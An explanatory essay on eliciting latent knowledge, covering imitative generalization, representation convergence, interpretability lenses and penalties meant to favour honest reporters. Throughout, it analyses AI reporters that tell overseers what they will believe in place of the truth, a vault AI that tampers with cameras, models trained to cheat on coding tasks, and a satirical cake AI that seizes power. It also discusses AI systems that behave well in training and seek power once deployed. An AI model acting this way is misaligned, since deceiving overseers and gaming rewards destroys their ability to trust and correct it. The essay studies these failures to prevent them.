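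### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

How much real networks' concepts differ from people's is an empirical question. The best-known reason for optimism is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks with different designs, training goals and data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, 2026). If so, any model that predicts the world well might end up representing diamonds.

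Researchers usually test whether two networks have learned similar representations by giving them the same inputs and comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. The networks' internal numbers can be completely different even when both place a photograph of a husky closer to one of a wolf than to one of a teapot. *Approximate Homomorphisms* also reviews reasons to expect networks to learn similar representations. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

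For imitative generalization, the important comparison is between networks and people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, as additional support. It proposes testing directly whether brains share the same representation of reality. If they do, models should match brain activity more closely as they get larger and more capable. Even a close match would not show whether a network had a usable counterpart to any particular concept.

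Some of the reported agreement may also come from the way researchers measure it. Larger networks have more room for chance correlations, which may account for part of the apparent convergence, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique that discusses Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the broad pattern of similarities survives calibration and generally grows stronger in more capable vision and language models, but that the agreement is much weaker under stricter tests that compare the actual distances. Convergence therefore seems real, but looser than the hypothesis suggests.

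*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a deeper objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose something inside a network becomes active whenever there is a diamond in the room. It may represent "diamond", or it may represent "diamond or anything that looks like one on camera". Both readings fit equally well as long as nobody shows the network a fake. The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from methods that measure what varies together, and these methods can't distinguish the two readings. The SmartVault's owner has the same problem, since the only difference he cares about is between a diamond and a picture of a diamond.

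A shared representation may also play no part in what a network does. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could use language models' internal activity to tell if an answer was correct. The information carried over from one model to another with 66% accuracy. But when the researchers removed the relevant activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions changed. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature that helps the model predict well because it tracks the fact they are interested in. By that standard, this feature would be poor evidence of what the models know.

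Most of this research concerns networks that process images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, such as the SmartVault's predictor.

### Reading a language model's unspoken words

Interpretability researchers can look for human concepts directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues developed a method called the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the model's internal activity would make it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text, on average over a thousand texts. They then used the lens to list the words that the model's internal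 activity made more likely at each stage of its computation, including words it never produced.

In one test, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", although that word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements on 50 questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. This is better evidence than similarity alone because it shows the model using a human concept to reach its answer.

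The lens also found concepts that the models' output didn't reveal. The researchers gave 40 ordinary programming requests to versions of a model whose training had taught them to cheat on programming tasks. As these versions began to answer, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the top readings, while a normal version showed almost none. This is roughly what a vault owner would want from a reporter. But the researchers had trained the fault into the model and chosen in advance which words to count.

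These readable words accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's summary, the model doesn't use them for most of what it does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. When Gurnee and colleagues examined features outside the readable part, they found mostly grammar and low-level bookkeeping, so the rest isn't necessarily alien.

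Another experiment shows that a model can use a quantity without representing it in words. The researchers asked the model to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked the model for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers, and changing those numbers changed the answer. This is encouraging for building a direct translator, because the model could put into words a quantity it had already been using. But it is an easy case, since people already have a word for the length of a line and can check the answer by counting.

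By design, the lens can find only concepts that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only single words or fragments. It would miss a concept that people have never named, or show it as a set of loosely related words. So finding human concepts with the lens doesn't show that the model has no others. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so there is good reason to expect them to acquire human concepts. There is much less reason to expect this of a predictor trained on camera footage and the movements of actuators.

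AlphaZero is a better test because it surpassed people without learning from their games, and it shares many of their chess concepts. But chess has a small board with every piece in view, and people and AlphaZero play by the same rules. The shared chess concepts are therefore only weak evidence that a model that predicts the whole world would share our concepts.

Even a clear reading of the word "diamond" wouldn't answer the owner's question. The lens is based on what a model is likely to output, and a model trained on human text may be likely to output what people would believe, whether or not it is true. Christiano and colleagues worry that researchers might find a neuron that means "a human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that its connections to other neurons might reveal this. Researchers can check this in cases where they know both the truth and what people would wrongly believe.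 They can't check it for an attack that no person has discovered, because they wouldn't know which cases to examine.

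## Whether simulating model-using overseers is still cheaper than honest reporting

Imitative generalization could remove the need to recognize an honest reporter. The original human simulator was dangerous because it simulated people reasoning with their old model of the world. If the overseers who write the labels reason with the predictor's model, a reporter that imitates them must reach the conclusions that follow from that model. Imitation and honest translation would then give the same answers, so it wouldn't matter which one training produced.

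The hope is that an overseer who uses z would give the same answer as the direct translator for every plan the vault's AI might consider, including plans unlike any in training. This requires z to contain everything the predictor has learned that bears on the question. The overseer also has to draw the same conclusions from it and be able to express them in terms such as "diamond" and "camera". The reporter can do its computation in any way, provided the answers agree.

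### When z matches the predictor and keeps human concepts

Suppose z contains the link between a pattern of memory use and a corrupted camera, and the word "camera" keeps its usual meaning. With the invented figures from before, an overseer who sees the pattern now puts the chance of corruption at 90%. The predictor's net contains the same link, so the direct translator also reports 90%, as does a reporter that imitates this overseer. Only a reporter that imitates people without z still reports 0.1%, and training penalizes it whenever the overseers stage this attack.

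The hope holds in this case, but mostly because z already contains the translation. For "diamond" to keep its meaning, z has to connect it correctly to the predictor's other variables, and the reporter was supposed to learn those connections. Having them in z instead of the reporter's weights helps, because people can read them and judge whether they are plausible. But this case assumes that the search has solved ontology identification, which a high score for z doesn't guarantee.

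Two reasoners with the same net can also reach different conclusions. A net determines every probability, but working one out may take more computation than anyone has. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an operator who writes a text and encrypts it. An observer with the same net could need exponential time to work out what she wrote. The predictor may likewise have learned shortcuts for inference that z leaves out, and overseers without them would miss things that z implies. So people would have to learn from z how to reason with the model as well as what it contains.

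### When people can use only a smaller model

The search for z might stop early because computation runs out, or people might be able to handle only a simplified version of z. Suppose z explains the attack on the computer's memory but leaves out another that works by slightly heating the camera. Overseers can stage the memory attack and label it correctly, but they can't deliberately stage the heating attack because they don't know it exists.

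A reporter that simulates these overseers will correctly report the memory attack, but it will say the diamond is safe under the heating attack. The direct translator gets both right, but nothing in training rewards it for this. As Christiano and colleagues point out, an operator could find an attack she doesn't understand only by luck, and she would be as surprised as anyone watching. If she didn't notice what had happened, she would label the diamond "safe", and training would penalize the translator for contradicting her.

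Christiano and colleagues still call this reporter a human simulator, even though it reasons with the best net that people can understand instead of their original one. Imitative generalization makes the reporter harder to fool, because a plan now has to exploit something outside z. But even if such plans are a tiny fraction of the total, the vault's AI may find one, because it searches many plans and picks one that gets good answers.

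z's accuracy in forecasting the footage is a poor guide to this danger. If the heating attack affected one video in ten million, leaving it out would barely change z's score. A z that predicts almost as well as the original network could therefore still lack a fact needed to judge whether a particular plan is safe.

### When z has no human concepts

In the remaining case, z matches the predictor but has no variable for a diamond. The overseer still has to label the training examples, which she can do in two ways.

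The overseer can ignore z and just watch the video. She then gives the same labels she would have given before anyone searched for z, and a reporter that imitates her is the original human simulator.

Or she can guess which of z's variables correspond to a diamond. Suppose she notices that variables 38 and 187 were equal in all 10,000 videos where the diamond was on its pedestal, and different in every video where it wasn't. She concludes that equality means "the diamond is there". If it actually means "the camera shows a diamond", her rule works in all 10,000 videos but fails when someone tampers with the camera. A reporter that copies her rule gets a perfect score on her labels. If any new training example includes tampering that she misses, the direct translator scores lower than that reporter.

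This can be harder to notice than the use of a smaller model, where overseers may know that their forecasts are worse than the predictor's. Here their forecasts are just as good, which could make them trust their guess about the diamond too much.

Developers could try to restore the missing concept by making z predict both the footage and the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" Including a variable for that answer would then help z predict correctly. But developers would have to choose the questions in advance, and the known answers would come from cases that people had already judged. A variable for "what people say about the diamond" would fit those answers at least as well as a variable for the diamond itself.

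### Preferring the simpler reporter

When the human simulator and the direct translator get the same score, developers could add a penalty that separates them, such as a penalty on complexity. *Weight decay*, for example, penalizes large weights, and early stopping ends training before a network can learn its most complicated solutions.

There is a good intuitive case that a human simulator is more complex than a translator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, including how every concept relates to the others, plus a method of inference and a way to extract the video from the predictor. A translator needs only the definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The difference should be even larger if developers train a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as where the diamonds are, because a simulator would still need most of the human model while a translator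 would need only a few concepts. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers who trusted one narrow reporter could then require a general reporter to agree with it.

The simulator can still be simpler than the translator, because its length depends on the human model while the translator's depends on the predictor. Suppose it takes 10⁷ numbers to describe the human model. If defining "diamond" takes 10⁵ numbers, the translator is much simpler. If the predictor is so large and unfamiliar that the definition takes 10⁹, the simulator is simpler, even for this one question. Christiano and colleagues imagine using a predictor that reasons about physical fields to count the people in a room. The translator would have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and people. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But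 the argument holds whenever the translation is longer than the human model, which could happen with the large objects in the Game of Life.

Giving z to the overseers makes simulating them more complex, because the reporter has to represent z too. If z is only slightly larger than the original human model, the added complexity is small. If z is as large as the predictor, the reporter would need a second copy of the predictor's model, or it could save space by using the predictor's own variables. A complexity penalty would then push the simulator towards translation. This effect helps most when z matches the predictor and retains human concepts, but developers also need it least in that case.

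A reporter might also save space by reusing what the predictor has already learned about people. A good predictor of camera footage has to model how people behave, and Christiano and colleagues consider some reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. This isn't their main counterexample, because a reporter without access to that knowledge could still learn to model people by itself. Model-using overseers should be somewhat harder to simulate this way, because ordinary footage doesn't show how people reason with z. For similar reasons, Christiano and colleagues would like to train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor can't determine with certainty what the human evaluators are capable of.

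### Preferring the faster reporter

Developers could instead penalize computation. The human simulator has to do inference in the human model before it can answer, while the translator might only have to look up an answer the predictor has already computed.

To compare the computation needed for simulation and honest reporting, suppose the original human model has N nodes, people's improved model z has 2N, and the predictor has 10¹² × N. These ratios come from a related argument by Christiano and colleagues. For the remaining figures, which are invented, suppose N is a million, a simulator needs 100 operations for each node of the model it reasons with, and a translator needs one operation for each value it reads.

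| Reporter | Nodes or values used | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates a person with the original model | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Simulates a person with z | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Translator that reads a millionth of the predictor | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Translator that looks up a few results | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |

If the answer is spread over a millionth of the predictor's 10¹⁸ nodes, translation takes 5,000 times as much computation as simulating a person with z. Reading each node may take very little computation, but translation has to read 10¹² of them. A penalty on computation would then favour the simulator, so it would be worse than no penalty.

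The result reverses if the predictor's inference has already brought the relevant information together. To forecast the footage, the predictor may have had to compute the diamond's location and store it in a small part of its network. A translator that reuses this result by looking up 10,000 values needs 1/20,000 as much computation as the simulator. With these figures, the translator needs less computation than the simulator if it reads fewer than 2 × 10⁸ values, or about one in every five billion of the predictor's nodes.

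Christiano and colleagues think this advantage might last as AI improves. A larger predictor does more inference, so a translator has more results to reuse. But a larger predictor may also spread its information over more nodes, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

The comparison also depends on how difficult the human inference is. The table assumes that 100 operations per node are always enough. Suppose instead that a thief could have used any combination of 30 methods, and the simulator had to repeat its inference for each one. There are about a billion combinations, so a single answer would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, 200,000 times as many as the more compute-intensive translator needs. An operator who staged the theft knows which methods she used, so she can label the example without searching.

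Exact inference in a realistic human model would include many problems like this, and some would be practically impossible. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the simulator would need to solve them to get a perfect score. If the problem is to read an encrypted message, the predictor probably can't solve it either. The translator then has nothing to report, and both reporters get the question wrong. For a penalty on computation to work, training therefore has to include questions that the predictor has answered but that take a lot of computation to answer from the video with the human model. Translation also has to save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could learn.

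Christiano and colleagues don't know how to construct such a dataset, but they can't rule one out, and they are more hopeful here than they were about their earlier counterexamples. This seems reasonable, because overseers could look for suitable questions by staging events that are simple to someone who knows what happened but very hard to reconstruct from a recording. It is uncertain whether the predictor would reconstruct these events in a form that a reporter could read with little computation.

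### A smaller substitute for the predictor

A large z might force any reporter that imitates the overseers to do a lot of computation. If z had as many nodes as the predictor, simulating a person who worked through all of it would take 10²⁰ operations at the rate above. Even the slower translator would take only 10¹² operations, a hundred million times fewer.

But the reporter only has to match the overseers' answers in training, and a much smaller model may be enough for that. Christiano and colleagues developed the idea of an intermediate model for a different defence, in which developers compare a reporter's answers across many situations and look for suspicious patterns. To hide these patterns, a dishonest reporter needs information about where people's expectations are systematically wrong. It could get this information by running the full predictor many times, which would take a great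 deal of computation.

The dishonest reporter could also use a model of size 2N, which is only slightly better than the human model. Where the two disagree, the human model is probably wrong, so the reporter can find many human errors without running the predictor. With the figures in the table, it could use this intermediate model almost 5,000 times before doing as much work as the slower translator.

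The same shortcut could weaken imitative generalization. Suppose the overseers use a learned world model z as large as the predictor, but their training labels depend on only a small part of it. A reporter could learn a compact model that reproduces those labels without modeling the rest of z. It would appear to have adopted the overseers' full understanding, but it would fail when a new plan exploited a part of z that never affected a label.

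Whether this can happen depends on how much z can be compressed without changing the training answers. If the labels draw on knowledge throughout z and the questions are varied enough, no small model will reproduce all the labels, and using the predictor's own results may be the way to answer that takes the least computation. If most of the questions concern ordinary break-ins, an intermediate model will probably be enough. So hard training questions are still needed with a better z, and may be needed even more, because they have to test much more knowledge.

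### Mistakes that a reporter can copy

All of this assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. At equal cost, a single one is enough to favour the simulator.

Model-using overseers are especially likely to make the same mistakes, because they all reason with the same z. If z contains the false claim that some pattern of memory use is harmless, every overseer who relies on that claim will miss the same attack. Hiring more overseers won't average the error out, and a reporter can learn the error from a few examples, as it learns any other regularity in the labels.

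In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes that a system can learn to predict from random ones. If an overseer occasionally presses the wrong button, the most probable label is still the true one, so the honest answer can still be the one most likely to be rewarded. But if she is wrong whenever a certain pattern appears, a system does better by predicting her mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that when training includes predictable mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward gives the overseer's answer instead of its own. The proof assumes that answers affect only the reward, which is true of a reporter trained on recorded footage but not of one whose answers decide what the vault does next.

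A computation penalty can outweigh a few labeling mistakes if translation takes little computation. Suppose the overseers label a million questions and get 20 wrong because of an error in z. A reporter loses one point each time its answer differs from the label. The simulator matches every label but uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in total. The honest translator loses 20 points but uses 10,000 operations per question, or 10¹⁰ in total. A penalty of more than about one point per 10¹³ operations therefore gives the translator the higher score.

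The penalty can't be too large, or training will favour a reporter that does very little computation. If the diamond is missing in 1,000 of the million examples, a reporter that always answers "safe" loses about 1,000 points and uses almost no computation. It overtakes the translator when the penalty reaches about one point for every 10⁷ operations, which still leaves developers a wide range of workable penalties. But if translation takes 10¹² operations per question, no penalty on computation will work, because any increase favours the simulator over the translator.

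Another reporter could beat both by translating honestly in general but copying the overseers' mistake about that one pattern of memory use, which would take almost no extra computation. This reporter is much better than a full simulator, since it gives false answers only where the overseers were predictably wrong. But an attack that uses the pattern would reliably produce a false report. The proof by Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it determines the system's answers only in the situations covered by training.

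Christiano and colleagues think that developers can probably reduce mistakes to a tolerable level. They suggest several methods:

- **Penalize only clear errors.** A reporter loses a point only if people are confident that another answer is unambiguously better. An honest answer then loses nothing where people are merely unsure. This works less well for probabilities, because people often can't say whether 10% or 90% was the better forecast.
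- **Have an AI critic point out how a label could be wrong.** Overseers can leave a question unlabelled if the criticism makes them uncertain, provided enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues admit that a very sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, so developers would need something like debate to keep it honest.
- **Train on fewer examples.** A reporter that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. With a billion labels, the rate would have to be about one in a billion to avoid almost all mistakes.
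- **Recheck the labels that have the most influence.** If a few examples make the difference between an honest reporter and a simulator, developers may be able to find them by measuring how each one affects training. They can then discard those examples or label them more carefully.

These methods should work best against careless mistakes. If z is wrong, an AI critic that relies only on z will make the same mistakes as the overseers, and a careful second look with the same z will confirm the original label. Correcting the error requires evidence from outside z. A critic with access to the predictor's knowledge could supply that evidence, but developers would first have to get the critic to report it honestly.

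Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as secondary because perfect labels might still produce a human simulator. They also expect that a method that reliably favoured honesty with perfect labels would tolerate a few mistakes. With imitative generalization, labelling errors and human simulation are hard to separate. Wherever the predictor knows more than z, the overseers may produce wrong labels. A weak z therefore hides attacks from the overseers, and training on their labels rewards a reporter for missing the same attacks.

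### Why perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues also consider what happens when an evaluator makes no mistakes in training. They describe training with *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for a system's decisions and rewards. Here the system decides how to answer a question, and it earns a reward if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An honest answer is the one that is most probable under the system's own model of the world, whether or not it is true.

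In one example, a system learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels, and later examines code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. As with the vault's two reporters, the labels can't show whether the system has learned to judge the code or to predict the engineer's verdict.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is always right in the situations used for training.
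3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one other situation.
4. Training is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in the training situations.

If these hold, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

Friedl and colleagues compare a goal that rewards the most probable answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour is optimal for both. A system that tries to agree with the evaluator in every situation therefore performs perfectly in training, and a training method that favours neither goal might produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this system repeats the error.

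The proof is short because it relies mainly on the fourth condition. If training might produce any system that does well, and one of those systems is dishonest, then training might produce a dishonest system. The proof states the earlier argument about two reporters with the same score precisely, and extends it beyond human evaluators to any fallible mechanism. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce a dishonest system.

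"Impossibility" is a strong word for the result, because Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what developers know. A training method can count as indifferent even if gradient descent would produce an honest system almost every time, as long as nobody can show that it would. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on how a system behaves in training.

The theorem also applies only when the system and its developers share the same set of variables, every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the answer is a single value rather than a probability. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch. If nothing in the system's model corresponds to the question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

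### Whether inspecting z avoids the theorem

Imitative generalization doesn't rely only on behaviour, because people can use their prior to choose between two versions of z that fit the data equally well. The theorem requires indifference between such versions, so its condition isn't met. The theorem also doesn't really cover the choice of z, because z is information for people to use, not a system rewarded for its answers.

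Developers train the reporter to match the overseers' answers, and nobody inspects how it produces them. The overseers act as the evaluator, so the theorem applies to this stage if its conditions hold. Inspecting z can help only by making the overseers better evaluators.

If z matches the predictor, retains human concepts and lets people draw the same conclusions, the overseers are never wrong about anything the predictor knows. Simulating them then always gives the same answers as honest reporting, so the theorem's third condition fails. If z is smaller than the predictor, the overseers will be wrong about some attacks and the theorem applies. If z has no human concepts, the theorem's assumption of shared variables fails. The owner is still unprotected in that case, because the overseers have to guess about the diamond and the reporter can copy their guesses.

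Two of Friedl and colleagues' other examples illustrate what z can contribute. In one, a drone sends its operator the laser measurements it uses to navigate. The operator sees all the numbers but can't tell what shapes they represent, and a good z could teach her to interpret them. In the other, astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle later saw it through a telescope. Someone without a telescope lacks Galle's observation as well as an understanding of the sky. If a predictor has sensors that the overseers can't access, even a perfect z won't let them work out all the information it has, so they need the sensor data too.

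Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. It keeps the final model from facing unfamiliar situations, but if z is too small, some of the overseers' mistakes will now appear in the training labels. Where those mistakes are predictable, the other proof by Friedl and colleagues applies, and training rewards the model for copying the mistakes.

Developers could also try to remove the indifference directly by judging the reporter on more than its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability to provide feedback. A penalty on computation is simpler, and it can rank two reporters that behave identically in training. The theorem doesn't establish which reporter would receive the smaller penalty, which depends on how much of the predictor the translator has to read.

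## Using the method together with penalties on the reporter

The penalties on complexity and computation don't depend on where in the predictor a reporter gets its information. Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty that does. It doesn't reliably produce an honest reporter, but a reporter that avoids this penalty without being honest may well contain an honest translation mixed with shortcuts. They suggest using imitative generalization to separate the translation from the shortcuts.

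### Penalizing what the predictor works out late

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last, because after that it has nothing left to work out. A human simulator needs this forecast, while a direct translator needs the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor computes earlier in order to forecast the video.

Developers can let the reporter choose which variables to read, then penalize it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty. In the detailed version, the reporter receives only those inputs and the random numbers the predictor uses to generate one possible course of events. It has to recompute anything else, so the penalty is automatically larger for variables the predictor computes later.

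Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after he has left. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed that the theft happened, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether anything on the video will reveal the theft.

This would be enough if training could produce only those two reporters. But with a very large predictor, each further variable a reporter reads adds a large penalty, so it does best to read from the beginning and stop as soon as it can settle the answer. It may even do better by spending a lot of computation looking for an argument that settles the answer early. An honest reporter would look for an argument about where the diamond is, but a reporter can sometimes stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will believe the diamond is safe.

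In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already certain that people won't believe he did. The reporter stops there and says the diamond is safe. The vault's AI might also rig the camera, because this would get a reassuring answer from the reporter.

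These invented figures are for a one-hour recording in which the predictor works out events minute by minute. The question is whether the diamond is in the room at minute 30. Each entry gives a reporter's answer and the latest minute it has to read.

| What happens | Human simulator | Direct translator | Reporter with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber leaves with the diamond at minute 10, and his screen rips at minute 50 | "No", 50 | "No", 10 | "No", 10 |
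| The camera's picture freezes at minute 2, and nobody touches the diamond | "Yes", 60 | "Yes", 30 | "Yes", 2 |
| A robber rigs the camera at minute 5 and takes the diamond at minute 25 | "Yes", 60 | "No", 25 | "Yes", 5 |

Suppose only the first two cases occur in training, with correct labels. All three reporters answer both correctly. The human simulator reads 55 minutes on average, the translator 20 and the reporter with the shortcut 6. The penalty eliminates the human simulator, but it selects the reporter with the shortcut, which gets the third case wrong. An operator could stage the third case to catch this failure, but she can only stage kinds of tampering that she understands.

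Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes similar penalties, and sorts most of the 197 entries to the center's 2022 contest by the counterexamples that defeat them. One version penalizes the reporter according to how many variables it reads. Another trains a second model to reconstruct the video from those variables, and penalizes the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes along, it can get around both penalties in almost the same way, because working out what people will believe may take fewer variables than working out what is true. Developers could restrict the reporter to a fixed set of variables for each question, but the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. For example, it might keep a list of statements about the world and add to it in whatever order it infers them.

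Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions about the room but no longer revealed what the video would show. The Alignment Research Center expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

### Having a person play the penalized game

The reporter with the shortcut can still mislead the vault's owner, but it improves on the human simulator. To answer at minute 10 in the first case, it has to recognize from the predictor's variables that the diamond is missing, so it needs part of what a direct translator contains. Christiano and colleagues think the hardest part of the problem is finding any task for which honest translation is the right strategy. They would be happy with a task where it was only a useful part of the strategy.

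If developers knew the shortcuts in advance, they could search for the translator that scores best in combination with them, and afterwards use the translator alone. But the best shortcuts depend on the predictor, the training questions and the way people reason, so nobody can list them beforehand. Imitative generalization could look for the translation and the shortcuts together:

1. Developers turn the reporter's training into a game. The player answers questions about the vault from the predictor's variables. She gains points for good answers and loses points for computation and for reading late variables.
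2. An amplified human, who has many AI assistants, plays to win, even where that means taking shortcuts.
3. The search looks for the z that gives her the highest score. Ideally this z contains a translation and a set of shortcuts as separate pieces that she can read.
4. Developers then stop the game and ask her for the most accurate answers she can give. She keeps the translation and ignores the shortcuts.
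5. They train the final reporter to imitate these answers, as in the original procedure.

In the camera example, z might list the variables that track the diamond's position. It might also include a rule that the player can answer "yes" once the camera can no longer show a theft. This rule wins points, but anyone who reads it can see that it is about what viewers will think. Without the rule, the player reads on to minute 25 and finds the theft.

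Developers can't easily split an ordinary reporter in this way. Gradient descent builds the translation, the shortcuts and the rules for choosing between them into the same weights, and nobody knows how to extract the translation alone. A person, by contrast, can use the same notes to win a game and later to tell the truth.

The game also uses z differently from the basic method, where z is a model of the world and the search may choose one that has no variable for a diamond. In the game, the predictor supplies the model and z explains how to answer questions from it, so a z that didn't cover diamonds would score badly. A z that only explained what people would believe could still score well, so the method also needs the penalties.

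The penalties therefore have to be strong enough to make translation worth using. If imitating people alone scores better, the search will find only imitation, and no translation will remain when the player drops her shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues are most optimistic about combining the penalties on computation and on late variables with checks that a reporter's answers are consistent across different situations. In 2021 they thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve these penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to rely on knowledge of honest translation.

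The search also has to be at least as good as ordinary training at finding ways to win. They think the human prior could make it significantly better. But the search has to put everything it finds into a form a person can use, which raises the old, unanswered question of whether imitative generalization is competitive. The 50% figure doesn't account for that question, so the chance that the whole plan works must be lower.

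Even a translation that wins the game may be less reliable than it looks, because the player needs it only when no shortcut settles the question sooner. If a shortcut always settles the question first when the camera has stopped working, the score doesn't depend on how accurate the translation is in those cases, which are the ones where the owner will need it. The human prior favours simple, general descriptions of the diamond, and such a description would probably still apply there. But this is a hope about how the translation generalizes, much like the original hope about the reporter.

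Christiano and colleagues also write that, given a powerful AI and very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust any plan if even one reporter mentioned tampering. They were unsure they could get imitative generalization working at all, but if they could, they thought it particularly promising in combination with penalties on complexity, computation and a lack of *specificity*. A direct translator depends on what each variable in one particular predictor means, while a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Developers can therefore penalize a reporter for working with many predictors. By itself this penalty is easy to evade, because a human simulator could check that it has the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. The check adds little to the simulator's length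 if the predictor has a short description.

### When the predictor itself learns or plans

So far the predictor has only done inference in a fixed model of the world. A large predictor might also contain a *learned optimizer*, a part that searches for good solutions while it runs. The reporter that looks for the earliest place to stop is also a learned optimizer, and the remedies for both are closely related.

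Suppose the predictor works out which objects are in the vault and then, while running, trains a small model to simulate their collisions faster. This inner model may contain knowledge found nowhere else in the predictor. To report that knowledge, the reporter would have to train an inner reporter, which could either answer honestly or imitate human answers. Ordinary training on human labels does not favor the honest one.

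Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to find where the inner learning happens and show this to people. People could then apply whatever method works on the outer predictor directly to the inner model, and use the results to answer questions they couldn't otherwise label. Christiano and colleagues hope it is easier to learn where the inner model is than to learn how to train a reporter for it, since the second task includes the first.

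A predictor could also plan its own thinking, using an inner model to choose which calculations to write down on something like scratch paper so that its forecast is as accurate as possible. The idea is to learn only the inner model, in a form that people can use, and leave out the planner around it. The planner has to contain the inner model, so the inner model alone may be simpler to learn. If amplified humans can use it as effectively as the planner did, the search no longer needs the planner. Developers would then get honest answers from the inner model and train the final system to imitate people who use it.

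One advantage is that developers would no longer depend on the planner's aims. A planner that answers questions well only to earn a high score might recognize an input that could never have appeared in training, and it could then give any answer. A person with the same inner model can still try to answer questions about that input truthfully.

Both suggestions assume that developers already know how to get honest answers from a simple predictor. Both also break one hard problem into smaller problems of the same kind, possibly many of them. The calculations on paper could include training yet another model, which would have knowledge of its own. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether learned optimizers would be straightforward to handle once the simple case was solved or would turn out to be most of the difficulty. They expected that the practical measures they would use at short notice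 would almost certainly fail for large enough models that contain learned optimizers.

### The cake-making AI

A deliberately silly example shows how imitative generalization could fit into a larger plan. Suppose that making delicious cakes is the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI. An AI called Cakey bakes cakes and receives a score from 1 to 10 for each. When it becomes intelligent enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time.

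To get Cakey's skills without building Cakey, developers use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let an amplified human make equally delicious cakes. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". People who followed such instructions would bake well but couldn't tell whether a plan for a cake would also kill someone. Developers therefore need a way to translate the simulation into concepts such as "people" and "alive". Christiano and colleagues believe that much of the plan's difficulty lies in this translation. The penalized game is one way to attempt it.

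An amplified human could use the translation to score possible futures, mainly by whether people are safe and still free to decide what they want. Developers would train a reward model on these scores, then use that model to train a second AI, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey. The same plan would work for any AI that developers reward for the consequences of its actions.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how the scoring could leave the hard moral questions to people's future selves. A person compares the versions of herself that could exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does. She chooses the one she would most trust with the next decision, the AI predicts whom that version would choose, and so on. At each step, people need only plain facts about what happened to the candidates, such as whether one of them missed a meal. After many steps, the last person in the chain judges the AI's action with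 far more understanding than the first one had. Small mistakes could still add up over a long chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it when they make choices that affect who they will become.

Even if all this worked, the second AI might behave well during training and seek power after deployment. Christiano and colleagues hope similar penalties would help, because developers again have to favour an honest system over another that earns the same score.

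### Routing an AI's thinking through a human imitator

In *ELK Proposal*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner suggests another way to make honest translation useful, which is to require the predictor to do part of its computation inside a simulation of the human labeller. For simplicity, Turner assumes that the simulation is perfect and reasons with a Bayes net.

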